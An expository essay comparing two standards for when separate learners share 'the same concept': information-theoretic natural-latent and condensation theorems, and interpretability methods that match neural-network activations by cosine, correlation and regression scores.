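# Two standards for "the same concept": abstraction theorems and activation-matching studies

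## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network trained to classify or generate images develops internal quantities that nobody specified in advance, and some of these track things people have words for. Two research traditions ask whether separate systems learn the same concepts in this way, but they define "same" differently. Theorists of abstraction treat a concept as a variable in a probabilistic model and prove when one model's variable determines the value of another's. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, record the internal values of two networks, called activations, and compute how well they match. Each group cites the other's results as support, usually without explaining why a result under one definition should apply under the other.

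*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and generators that turn random vectors into pictures. Nobody had trained either kind of network to identify trees, yet both contained "tree units". A unit here is one filter in one layer, which outputs a number for every position in the image. To label a unit, Bau and colleagues marked the positions where its output was in its top 1%, used a separate segmentation model to mark the positions belonging to each of 1,825 visual concepts, and divided the overlap of the two regions by their union. They labeled the unit with the concept that had the highest ratio.

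That criterion is fairly loose. The catalogue of labelled units starts at a ratio of 4%, and a unit that scored 9% for airplanes detected them well enough on new images. But the units do affect the networks' output. When the researchers switched off the four units most important for recognising ski resorts (detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees), accuracy on that class fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. In a network that generates outdoor church scenes, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network drew the parts of the building that the trees had hidden.

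Do the classifier and the generator have the same concept of a tree? An experimenter could feed the generator's pictures to the classifier, record the activations of the tree units in both models, and correlate them. Under the *matching standard*, the concepts are the same if the correlation, or some other *similarity score*, is high. A theorist would start from the *observables*, the parts of the world that both models predict, and look for the *latent*, the extra variable that each model adds to explain them. Under the *theorem standard*, the concepts are the same if each latent is a function of the other, exactly or to within a few bits. This standard does not refer to units or layers.

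### Two hypotheses about convergence

On the theoretical side the broad claim is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He split it into three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it.
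- Human-compatibility: those summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth's usual example is a gear. It consists of an enormous number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters for predicting the rest of the gearbox. A person, a network and an alien engineer should therefore all track the angle. Wentworth considered abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims, to be tested by running a detailed physical simulation and checking whether the information that survives at a distance is small and recognisable. He called convergence "a more mathematical claim", but he also proposed testing it by training a predictor in a simulated world whose abstractions the researcher already knows, then looking for those abstractions inside the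 predictor.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long critical review of this programme, divided the hypothesis differently. They separated the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical concept, redundant or conserved information, describes those abstractions well. Someone can accept either claim without the other. Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that the hypothesis needs the useful abstractions to be roughly discrete, and they found no theorem that shows this. A gear, for example, has a rotational velocity and a temperature, and a system could in principle track any weighted sum of the two. If every weighting were equally good, learners could choose from a continuum of slightly different abstractions, and it would make little sense to ask whether two learners share one.

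Interpretability has its own version, the universality hypothesis. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it in *Zoom In* as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They define a feature as a scalar function of the input that corresponds to a direction in a layer, and a circuit as a set of features with the weights that connect them. They had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four families of vision network, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also noted that correlation can mislead as a test of whether features are analogous, because importantly different features can correlate highly. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on many of the same pictures.

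The two hypotheses sound similar but differ in what has to recur. Wentworth's requires the same summaries, which are pieces of information that a learner may store in any form. The hypothesis from Olah and colleagues requires the same features and, in its full statement, the same pattern of weights between them.

### How each side borrows from the other

*Alignment By Default* (2020) contains an early inference from a finding about units to a claim about information. Wentworth observed that a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest predicts everything about its trees, yet contains nothing simple that one could point to as "tree". Predictive power alone therefore does not explain why neural networks so often have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. His explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that real systems pass around because they cannot pass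 around every detail. This may well be right, but it needs the premise that the unit carries the summary and not some correlate of it, and that premise is open to the same worry as in the case of fur and dogs.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make the same move more formally in *Natural Latents*. Their introduction cites three kinds of evidence that concepts converge in networks: work on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into interpretable pieces; the practical success of merging separately fine-tuned models; and Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). That last paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argues that networks with different data and training goals are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The theorems, however, are about two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of some observables X₁ and X₂ but may use entirely different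 latents to explain them, and no definition or proof refers to network activations.

Others have also connected the two literatures. The entry *Natural abstractions* in an online survey of alignment research lists the paper by Huh and colleagues among the outputs of the natural-abstractions agenda. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) cites similarity results as motivation and looks for convergence among transducers, abstract machines that turn input sequences into output sequences while keeping an internal state. It explicitly states its connecting premise, the expectation that each internal layer of a network encodes a world model through some such abstraction. A *bridging assumption* is a premise of this sort, which has to hold before a result under one standard implies anything under the other.

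### Measuring information

The theorem standard uses terms from information theory, and a small example covers most of them. A *random variable* is a quantity that takes different values with given probabilities. If we draw a photograph at random from a collection in which half the pictures show a tree, we can define a random variable T that is 1 if the photograph shows a tree and 0 if it does not.

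The *entropy* of T is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

With even odds, this is 1 bit. If nine in ten photographs showed a tree, it would be 0.47 bits, because a guess of "tree" would usually be right.

A careless labeller looks at each photograph from the even collection and gives a verdict S that is right nine times in ten, whether or not there is a tree. The *conditional entropy* H(T|S) is the average uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows S. Here it is 0.47 bits. With a perfect labeller it would be zero, and in general H(Y|X) = 0 exactly when X determines Y. Wentworth and Lorell use this to allow a margin of error, counting Y as determined by X to within ε when H(Y|X) ≤ ε. Whether ε is small depends on the entropy of Y. Half a bit is small for a latent with twenty bits of entropy, but T has only one bit, so a margin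 of half a bit would count T as determined by the careless labeller's verdict.

*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Here, I(T;S) = H(T) − H(T|S) = 0.53 bits, and the value is the same whichever of the two variables is known.

The *KL divergence* compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

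and gives the average penalty, in bits, for relying on Q when P is true. Someone who believes that 90% of the photographs show trees when 50% do pays 0.74 bits per photograph. The reverse mistake costs 0.53, so this is no ordinary distance. Its use in the theorems is to measure how badly a claim of independence fails. Take the true joint distribution of T and S as P and, as Q, the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same individual frequencies: the divergence is 0.53 bits, which is their mutual information again.

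All these quantities depend only on probabilities, so swapping the labels 0 and 1, or encrypting every value, changes none of them. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a one-to-one scrambling that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled variable has maximal mutual information with the original but is useless in practice for recovering it.

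### Measuring networks

An *activation* is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. For example, a layer of two neurons might produce the activation (2, 1) for a photograph. A *direction* is a vector in the same space, such as (0.6, 0.8). Researchers use the projection of the activation onto the direction, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, as the strength of the concept that the direction represents. The two single neurons correspond to the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Researchers also study other directions because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

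A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, small network that researchers train on the first network's activations to untangle such mixtures. It turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and large or numerous non-zero entries. For a layer of 512 neurons, the list might have 8,000 entries. A given photograph might activate thirty of them, including one that is active for trees and little else. Each entry, with its direction, is a *dictionary feature*.

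A *linear map* turns one list of numbers into another by taking weighted sums. The map from (x, y) to (x + y, x − y) sends (2, 1) to (3, 1). It loses no information, since one can solve for x and y, but each new number mixes both old ones. If two layers are related by this map, a score that compares neurons one by one would count them as different, while a score that first allows any linear map would count them as the same. Conditional entropy would also show no difference, and would still show none after a one-way permutation, where a linear comparison would fail. A large part of the difference between the standards is how much rearrangement they allow.

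Once we specify how often each input occurs, an activation is also a random variable, and we can calculate its entropy. That alone does not make it a latent in the theorists' sense, because they define a latent by its role in relation to the observables.

### Theorem, premises, hypothesis

People who speak of "confirming" natural abstractions can mean three different things, each with its own kind of evidence.

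Suppose two models agree about the observables, and each has a latent that accounts for all the dependence among the observables and can be recovered from any one of them alone. Then each latent determines the other. This is a theorem, established by proof, so it could be wrong only if the proof contains a mistake. Two networks with thoroughly different concepts would not refute it, because they would fall outside its premises.

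Whether the premises hold in a given case is a matter of fact. Wentworth and Lorell argue, informally, that they hold approximately for the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, since any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature and the chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. Such claims depend on how one divides the system into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles that are always on the same side of zero, so that either position reveals the shared side. If the same pair is described by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles, the two variables no longer share this redundant information. Bau's networks raise a more basic difficulty, because the classifier has no model of the observables. The generator produces whole pictures, but the classifier outputs a scene label and gives no probabilities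 for how one half of a picture goes with the other. One would have to supply the classifier with such a model before asking whether the two networks agree about the observables.

The broad hypothesis is that training and evolution lead many kinds of learners to the same abstractions. Experiments on many systems bear on it, but a theorem would do so directly only if it derived the latents from the learning process. In 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner found no result that implied any form of universality, and they advised against treating the existing theorems as significant evidence for most of the programme's key claims. The 2025 theorems do not fill that gap, because they begin with agents who already have latents of the required kind. Wentworth and Lorell say that convergence "wasn't the main focus" of their paper. They offer an intuition instead of a proof, which is that a system that must predict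 one thing from another through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest variable sufficient for the prediction.

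## How abstraction theorems define sameness

Two models can make identical predictions and still work quite differently inside. Wentworth and Lorell take this problem from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and their theorems solve part of it by giving a condition under which models that agree on predictions must also agree on a latent. Many latents that a sensible model might use fail this condition.

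### Two agents and one set of observables

Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. The two agents must assign the same probabilities to the observables and divide them into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. People usually picture these parts as two places or two times, but the mathematics works for any division. The agents may disagree about everything else.

A latent Λ is a *mediator* if someone who already knows Λ can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is the average amount, in bits, that they can still learn, so it measures the error when a latent mediates only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to be mediators, because a latent is supposed to explain whatever connects the observables.

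A latent Λ is a *redund* if each observable alone determines it, so that H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both zero or small. For example, the colour of a bicycle in a photograph is a redund because any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. A *natural latent* is both a mediator and a redund.

In an exact example, a coin toss selects red or black, and someone then draws one card of that colour from each of two ordinary packs. The two cards are X₁ and X₂. Either card reveals the colour, so the colour is a redund. Once the colour is known, the first card doesn't help in guessing the second, so the colour is also a mediator. The suit of the first card is not a redund, because the second card reveals the first card's colour but not its suit.

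The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is only an approximate case. Chaotic motion erases every connection between two distant chunks of the gas except their shared temperature, but neither chunk determines that temperature to the fiftieth decimal place. H(Λ|X₁) can therefore be small only if Λ is the temperature rounded to a precision that each chunk can determine on its own.

With a die of unknown bias, the choice of observables matters more. The bias mediates exactly between any number of rolls, but one roll reveals almost nothing about the bias, so redundancy fails if every roll counts as a separate observable. Wentworth and Lorell first relax the condition, noting that any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate. They then recommend treating the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the other 500 as X₂, partly because their error bound grows with the number of observables. This regrouping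 leaves the die and the probabilities unchanged.

### Why a mediator determines every redund

All the later results rest on one inequality. Let Λ be any latent that approximately mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ any latent that is approximately a redund over them. Then

$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'|X_1) + H(\Lambda'|X_2)$$

If the three errors on the right are zero, Λ determines Λ′. Each error involves only the observables and one of the latents, so Alice and Bob can each calculate their own errors without a theory of how their latents relate.

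The proof takes two steps. First, split the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would survive:

$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) = I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'|\Lambda,X_1)$$

Extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty, so the surviving part is at most H(Λ′|X₁). Next, bound the part that X₁ removes. X₁ shares at least as much information with the pair (Λ′, X₂) as with Λ′ alone, and the chain rule divides what it shares with the pair:

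$$I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda) \le I(\Lambda',X_2;X_1|\Lambda) = I(X_2;X_1|\Lambda) + I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda,X_2)$$

The last term cannot exceed the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given X₂, which is at most H(Λ′|X₂). Adding the pieces gives the inequality.

X₁ and X₂ both contain the redund, and anything they share must pass through the mediator, so the mediator contains the redund too. Wentworth and Lorell prove this for any number of observables by manipulating Bayes nets, which are diagrams of which variables depend on which.

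Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂, the bias is Λ, and the median of the first batch is Λ′. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median. The second batch nearly determines it too, because the two medians can differ only when the coin is close to fair, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell count this error for both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. They leave the sharper figure as an exercise, and the inequality above gives it directly as 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The true value is lower,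 about 0.04 bits by a normal approximation.

These errors are small compared with the median's one bit of entropy. But the result holds in only one direction. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, nearly all of it about the bias, and knowing the median leaves about 2.9 of those bits unexplained. The median is therefore a good redund but a poor mediator, and it comes nowhere near determining the bias.

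### Smallest mediator, largest redund

When the conditions hold exactly, every mediator determines every redund. An exact natural latent Λ is both, so it is the smallest mediator and the largest redund. Any latent that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ therefore contains all the information in Λ and possibly more. In the card game, the identity of the first card is a mediator with 5.7 bits of entropy, including the one bit of colour, and a constant is a redund with zero bits.

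If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents, each determines the other. This is the isomorphism result on which the theorem standard rests. When each of them has errors of at most ε, the inequality applied in both directions gives

$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) \le 3\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda|\Lambda') \le 3\varepsilon$$

If two agents each find a natural latent over the same observables, their latents are the same except for relabelling and a difference of a few bits.

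### When Alice can be sure of a translation

Alice may want to know that her latent, Λᴬ, can be translated into the model of Bob, whom she has never met. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents are mediators and that the agents agree on the observables. They prove that Λᴬ is a function of Bob's latent, Λᴮ, for every Λᴮ he might have, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

One half is the minimality result again: if Λᴬ is natural, every mediator determines it, and Bob's latent is a mediator.

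For the other half, suppose Alice has her guarantee. It must hold for any mediator Bob picks, including X₁ itself, which is a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. So X₁ must determine Λᴬ. Bob could also pick X₂, so X₂ must determine Λᴬ too. Together, these two requirements are redundancy, and since Λᴬ was a mediator by assumption, it is natural.

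The argument carries over to approximate guarantees. If Alice's latent always has at most ε bits of entropy given Bob's, her two redundancy errors are at most ε. Conversely, if those errors are at most ε, the entropy of her latent given Bob's is at most 2ε bits plus Bob's mediation error.

Alice might explain the cards by a latent that records the colour and whether the first card is a face card. This latent mediates, but if Bob uses the second card as his latent, he cannot recover whether the first is a face card, so Alice has no guarantee.

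The "only if" half depends on allowing an odd modeller like Bob, who explains one observation by using the other as the explanation. Wentworth and Lorell claim this half only "absent further constraints". If people, animals and trained networks all prefer some narrower class of latents, they could agree on many that are not natural. A latent's failure to meet the natural-latent conditions is therefore no evidence that real learners will disagree about it.

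The guarantee is also one-sided, because Bob's latent may contain any amount of information that Alice's does not. The two are the same under the theorem standard only if Bob's latent is also natural.

A more awkward limitation is that the theorems assume both agents have the same distribution over the observables. They tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but a reply in the LessWrong discussion of Wentworth and Lorell concedes that they do not tolerate errors in agreement between the agents' distributions, as the tiny-mixtures counterexample shows. The reply adds that a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs all computable hypotheses, partly avoids the problem. Separately trained systems will hardly ever assign exactly the same probabilities to everything, so any application of the theorems to them has to deal with the mismatch.

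### What "determines" leaves open

In the exact case, "Λ determines Λ′" means that some function maps each value of Λ to the right value of Λ′. In the approximate case, it means that H(Λ′|Λ) is small. A footnote in the earlier post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a small H(Λ′|Λ) implies any other sense of "determined", such as the existence of a function that gives the right value with high probability.

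If H(Λ′|Λ) is low, Λ′ can usually be guessed from Λ. When it is h bits, someone who always guesses the most probable value of Λ′ given Λ will be right at least a fraction 2⁻ʰ of the time, which is 96% for Carol's 0.058 bits. But Λ′ can also be easy to guess when the entropy is high. If Λ′ is zero 99% of the time and otherwise one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely strings, guessing zero is nearly always right, yet the entropy exceeds ten bits.

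The theorems do not restrict the form of the function, which could be a weighted sum or a lookup table with no pattern in it. They also do not limit how much computation it can require, so Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of Alice's and still count as the same.

The theorems also don't specify where in a network to look for a concept. Because X₁ is a mediator, its raw pixels determine every redund just as surely as any unit in the last layer does. The theorem applies to both an unprocessed input and a finished concept, and only an added premise about how networks store information could distinguish them.

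### When an exact natural latent exists

If Λ is an exact redund over X₁ and X₂, then Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, so the two observables obey a deterministic constraint. For Λ to mediate as well, X₁ and X₂ must be independent given the value of that constraint. Wentworth and Lorell show that this condition is also sufficient for an exact natural latent to exist.

One can see this in a table with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. An exact natural latent exists if one can reorder the rows and columns so that all the probability lies in separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each block. The latent is the block's label. The table for the two cards has 52 rows, 52 columns and two blocks. When X₁ and X₂ are independent, the whole table is one block and a constant latent qualifies, but the variables share no information.

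Information theorists had studied the two halves of the definition separately in the 1970s, as *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) points out. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner considered the largest variable that two people can each compute with certainty, one from X₁ and the other from X₂. Its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information. Aaron Wyner approached the matter from the other side in 1975, looking for the simplest variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. The information that this variable carries about the pair is the Wyner common information. In the terms used here, Gács and Körner measured the largest exact redund and Wyner the smallest exact mediator. For every pair of variables,

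$$\text{Gács–Körner} \;\le\; I(X_1;X_2) \;\le\; \text{Wyner}$$

and an exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal. For the two cards, each is one bit.

The three quantities differ for most pairs. The truth about the tree photographs and the careless labeller's verdict share 0.53 bits. The Gács–Körner quantity is zero because all four combinations of truth and verdict occur, so no feature of one is certain to match a feature of the other. Wyner's quantity, the information needed to explain the correlation completely, is 0.87 bits, which is more than the two share. His mediator is a hidden fair bit, and the truth and the verdict are both copies of it, each wrong about 5% of the time.

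A small amount of noise can also rule out an exact natural latent. If two people see the same fair bit, all three quantities are one bit. If one person's copy is replaced with a fresh coin toss in 1% of cases, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner quantity drops to zero. Real measurements nearly always contain some noise, so a theory of exact natural latents would apply to almost none of them.

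### Latents that contain noise of their own

The theorems of the 2025 paper use the *deterministic* definition of a natural latent, in which each observable nearly determines the value of Λ. An older, looser *stochastic* definition keeps the mediation condition but replaces H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) with I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂). Under this definition, X₁ can leave much uncertainty about Λ, as long as also knowing X₂ would reduce it only slightly.

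A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, August 2025) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of latent. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up below a certain temperature, and a person gets goose bumps below nearly the same temperature. The temperature mediates between the mirror and the skin. Someone who looks at either one learns nearly as much about the temperature as someone who looks at both, but doesn't learn its exact value. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent. The corresponding deterministic latent has two values, above and below the threshold.

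The choice of definition affects what "the same" can mean. Suppose Alice's latent is the colour of the cards together with ten tosses of her own coin, and Bob's is the colour together with ten tosses of his. Both are stochastic natural latents, but neither determines the other, because neither agent knows the other's tosses. An earlier version of the paper by Wentworth and Lorell used the stochastic definition, so it reached only the weaker conclusion that Alice's latent adds no information about the observables once Bob's is given. Getting a function from one latent to the other requires the deterministic definition.

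Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one exists too, even though the deterministic definition is stricter. In the exact case this is easy, because the block label serves as the deterministic latent. For the approximate case they offered a bounty and then, in August 2025, announced a proof in which the errors grew by a factor of about nine. The proof first replaced the latent with a fresh sample from its distribution given one observable. In the bathroom example, this means replacing the true temperature with one drawn at random from those compatible with the state of the mirror. The proof then improved the new latent until reducing any one of its errors would increase another, and merged any values that implied the same distribution for the mirror.

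The sampling step relied on an earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this result did not hold. Wentworth and Lorell had rewritten their paper around the deterministic definition because they believed this lost no generality, and they had to add a notice saying that this was an open question again. The theorems in the paper were unaffected, because they assume a deterministic natural latent, but it was unclear how often their premises hold.

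A new proof came about a year later. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, describes spending roughly a month getting language models to write the argument in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. The result concerns sums of errors. For any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of the observables with

$$I(X_1;X_2|\Gamma) + H(\Gamma|X_1) + H(\Gamma|X_2) \;\le\; C\,\big[\,I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda) + I(\Lambda;X_1|X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2|X_1)\,\big]$$

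where C is the same number in every case. Lorell's value for C was 1,771. He declined to write the proof out in prose, calling it unfit "for even impolite human company". One commenter had independently written a formal statement of the same conjecture by hand, and was able to connect Lorell's proof to it and check the combination. That deals with the most obvious worry about a proof by machine, which is that it might establish something other than what its author intended.

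The theorem's usefulness depends on the size of C. A constant Γ has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂), so the theorem guarantees something better than a constant only when the stochastic latent's errors total less than I(X₁;X₂)/C. Later comments on *Redux* report reducing C to 698 and then to 96, and a proof that it cannot be below 1.948. At C = 96, the errors must total less than about 1% of the shared information. Experiments suggest that the true value of C is close to 2, which would make the theorem informative for much noisier latents.

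When the guarantee applies, Γ is a redund and Λ is a mediator, so the inequality proved earlier implies that Λ approximately determines Γ. The deterministic latent Γ therefore carries part of the information in the stochastic latent Λ, with less noise. The fogging threshold is related to the temperature in the same way.

A tidier version of the theorem, in which Γ mediates at least as well as Λ and keeps its redundancy errors within a fixed multiple of Λ's, is false. Another commenter posted a counterexample, produced by the language model Claude Opus 5, that works for the tree photographs and the labeller's verdicts. Let Λ reveal the truth about one photograph in a hundred, chosen at random, and be blank for the rest. It explains slightly more of the correlation than a constant does, and its redundancy error is under 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent that explains as much cannot be constant,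 and every non-constant one has redundancy errors totalling at least 0.47 bits.

### How small the errors can be

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives an identity that connects the three stochastic errors for any latent and any distribution:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2|X_1) + I(\Lambda;X_1|X_2) \;=\; \big[\,I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2) - I(X_1;X_2)\,\big] + I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)$$

The left side contains the redundancy errors. The bracket on the right is the amount by which the latent's information about the observables exceeds the information the observables share with each other, and the final term is the mediation error. If Λ mediates exactly, its information about the observables is at least Wyner's quantity, so its redundancy errors add up to at least Wyner's quantity minus the mutual information. That difference is 0.34 bits for the labelled photographs.

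The post then works out the full trade-off for two variables with a joint Gaussian distribution and correlation ρ. Exact mediation requires a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1+ρ) bits on each side. This minimum rises toward half a bit as the variables become more alike, but drops to zero when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.8, the variables share 0.74 bits, and leaving 0.05 of those unexplained lowers the redundancy error on each side from 0.42 to 0.26 bits. The lowest level all three errors can reach together is about 0.16 bits at this correlation, and it rises to 0.21 as the correlation approaches one. Deterministic errors are never smaller than stochastic ones, so these lower bounds apply to them too.

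The same limit applies to the biased die. If Alice has one long run of rolls and Bob has another, adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, however long the runs are. For a coin, or any other single unknown quantity, halving the variance adds half a bit of information about that quantity. So the errors of the bias as a natural latent don't vanish as the data accumulate. They shrink only relative to the information the runs share, which keeps growing. Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips already share 3.9 bits.

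From this, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* concludes that two observers with different views of the same world never hold exactly the same concept. That may be strictly true, but the half-bit arises because the latent is continuous. If Carol knows that the bias is either 0.1 or 0.9, a batch of 1,000 flips settles which, with less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ bits of uncertainty left over, and the bias is for all practical purposes an exact natural latent. This is a quantitative counterpart to Chan, Lang and Jenner's point that the natural abstraction hypothesis needs discrete abstractions. The theorems are strongest when the latent has a few well-separated possible values, and they always leave some uncertainty when it is continuous.

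### Condensation, a theorem about many latents at once

A natural latent is a single undivided variable, but most models of complicated things have many latents that concern different parts of them. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers models with many latents. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains how the two theories are related.

In condensation, a model has a latent for each group of observables, though most latents may be empty. The latent for a group contributes to every observable in the group and no others, and the latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it exactly. The model's score on a set of observables is the total entropy of every latent that contributes to any of them, counting only what each latent adds to those above it in the hierarchy. This score is never less than the entropy of the observables.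 A condensation is *perfect* if its score equals that entropy for every set.

The summary illustrates this with 36 points in a plane, which form four clusters arranged in two groups. A model that treats the points as a sequence, with each point depending on all the earlier ones, scores perfectly on the whole sequence but badly on the last point alone, because generating that point requires all the others. A generative network that turns one random vector into all 36 points scores well only on the full set. A model with separate latents for the centres of the groups, the centres of the clusters and the shapes of the clusters scores close to the minimum on most sets. All three models could make the same predictions, so the scores favour one way of organising those predictions.

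Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. Any single observable in a group must determine the group's latent, and the latents must depend on one another in a particular order, with those for larger groups above those for the smaller groups they contain. If two condensations of the same observables are both perfect, a group's latent and the latents for all larger groups that include it, taken together in either condensation, determine the corresponding set in the other. The individual latents need not match one to one, because the two condensations can place the same information at different levels of the hierarchy.

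The isomorphism of natural latents follows as a special case. For the two cards, let the latent for the pair be the colour and the latent for each single card be that card. Every score is at its minimum and nothing lies above the colour, so the colour in Alice's model and the colour in Bob's determine each other. The construction still works with approximate natural latents, but the error doubles.

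In the other direction, an approximate condensation yields a natural latent over any subset of the observables. This latent is usually weak, meaning that it can be recovered from all but one of the observables but not necessarily from each alone. The stronger kind requires that almost no information is shared by only some members of the subset.

Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect condensations. It compares a latent in one model with a somewhat larger set of latents in the other, to allow for information that has leaked into neighbouring latents. It is hard to judge so far how widely the theorem applies in practice. *Research directions in condensation* builds an almost perfect condensation from the biases of several dice, each rolled many times, but calls for better-developed examples to which the theorems would apply.

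## How activation-matching studies define sameness

The most direct way to apply the theorem standard to networks would be to measure the mutual information between their layers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) considered and rejected this measure in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If every layer of a network is invertible, each layer contains all the information in the input. The mutual information between any two layers then equals the entropy of the input, so the measure would count the first layer as the same as the last.

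Most experimenters instead use scores that also depend on how a network arranges its information, and their thresholds for a match vary considerably.

### Comparing directions

Suppose two research groups each find a direction for trees in the same layer of the same network. The obvious comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

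The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with the first neuron's direction, (1, 0).

Whether a cosine is high depends on the number of dimensions. In a layer of 768 neurons, a common width for small language models, two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.07 of zero. Even the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would reach only about 0.15. Learned directions tend to lie closer together than random ones because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Even so, a cosine of 0.7 is unlikely to occur by chance.

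The cosine takes no account of which inputs the network actually receives. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the projections onto u and v is

$$\frac{u^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}}$$

The correlation between activations along two directions equals the cosine between those directions when activations vary equally in every direction, but not in general. Two neurons in the same layer have perpendicular directions even if their outputs correlate at 0.9. So a fur detector and a dog detector could look like one concept by correlation but unrelated by cosine.

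Directions from two different networks have no meaningful cosine until someone relates the two spaces. The usual way is to run the same n inputs through both networks and record the activations as two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, one looks for the linear map B that best predicts X from Y. Kornblith and colleagues give the share of variance that the best map explains:

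$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\min_B \|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An invertible linear transformation of Y doesn't change R², because B can undo it, but stretching some directions of X does, because those directions then make up more of the variance to explain. The score is also asymmetric, so Y may predict X well even when X predicts Y badly.

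A fitted map lets researchers move a direction from one space to the other and compare it by cosine with directions there, but the rule for moving it depends on how the direction is used. If the map sends each activation a to Ma, a vector v that the network adds to its activations becomes Mv. A vector u used to read off a concept by projection must become (M⁻¹)ᵀu, because only this leaves the value of the projection unchanged. Suppose M triples the second coordinate and leaves the first alone. Then (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 2.4) under the first rule and about (0.6, 0.27) under the second, and the cosine between the results is only 0.62. A cosine computed after fitting a map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the researcher used.

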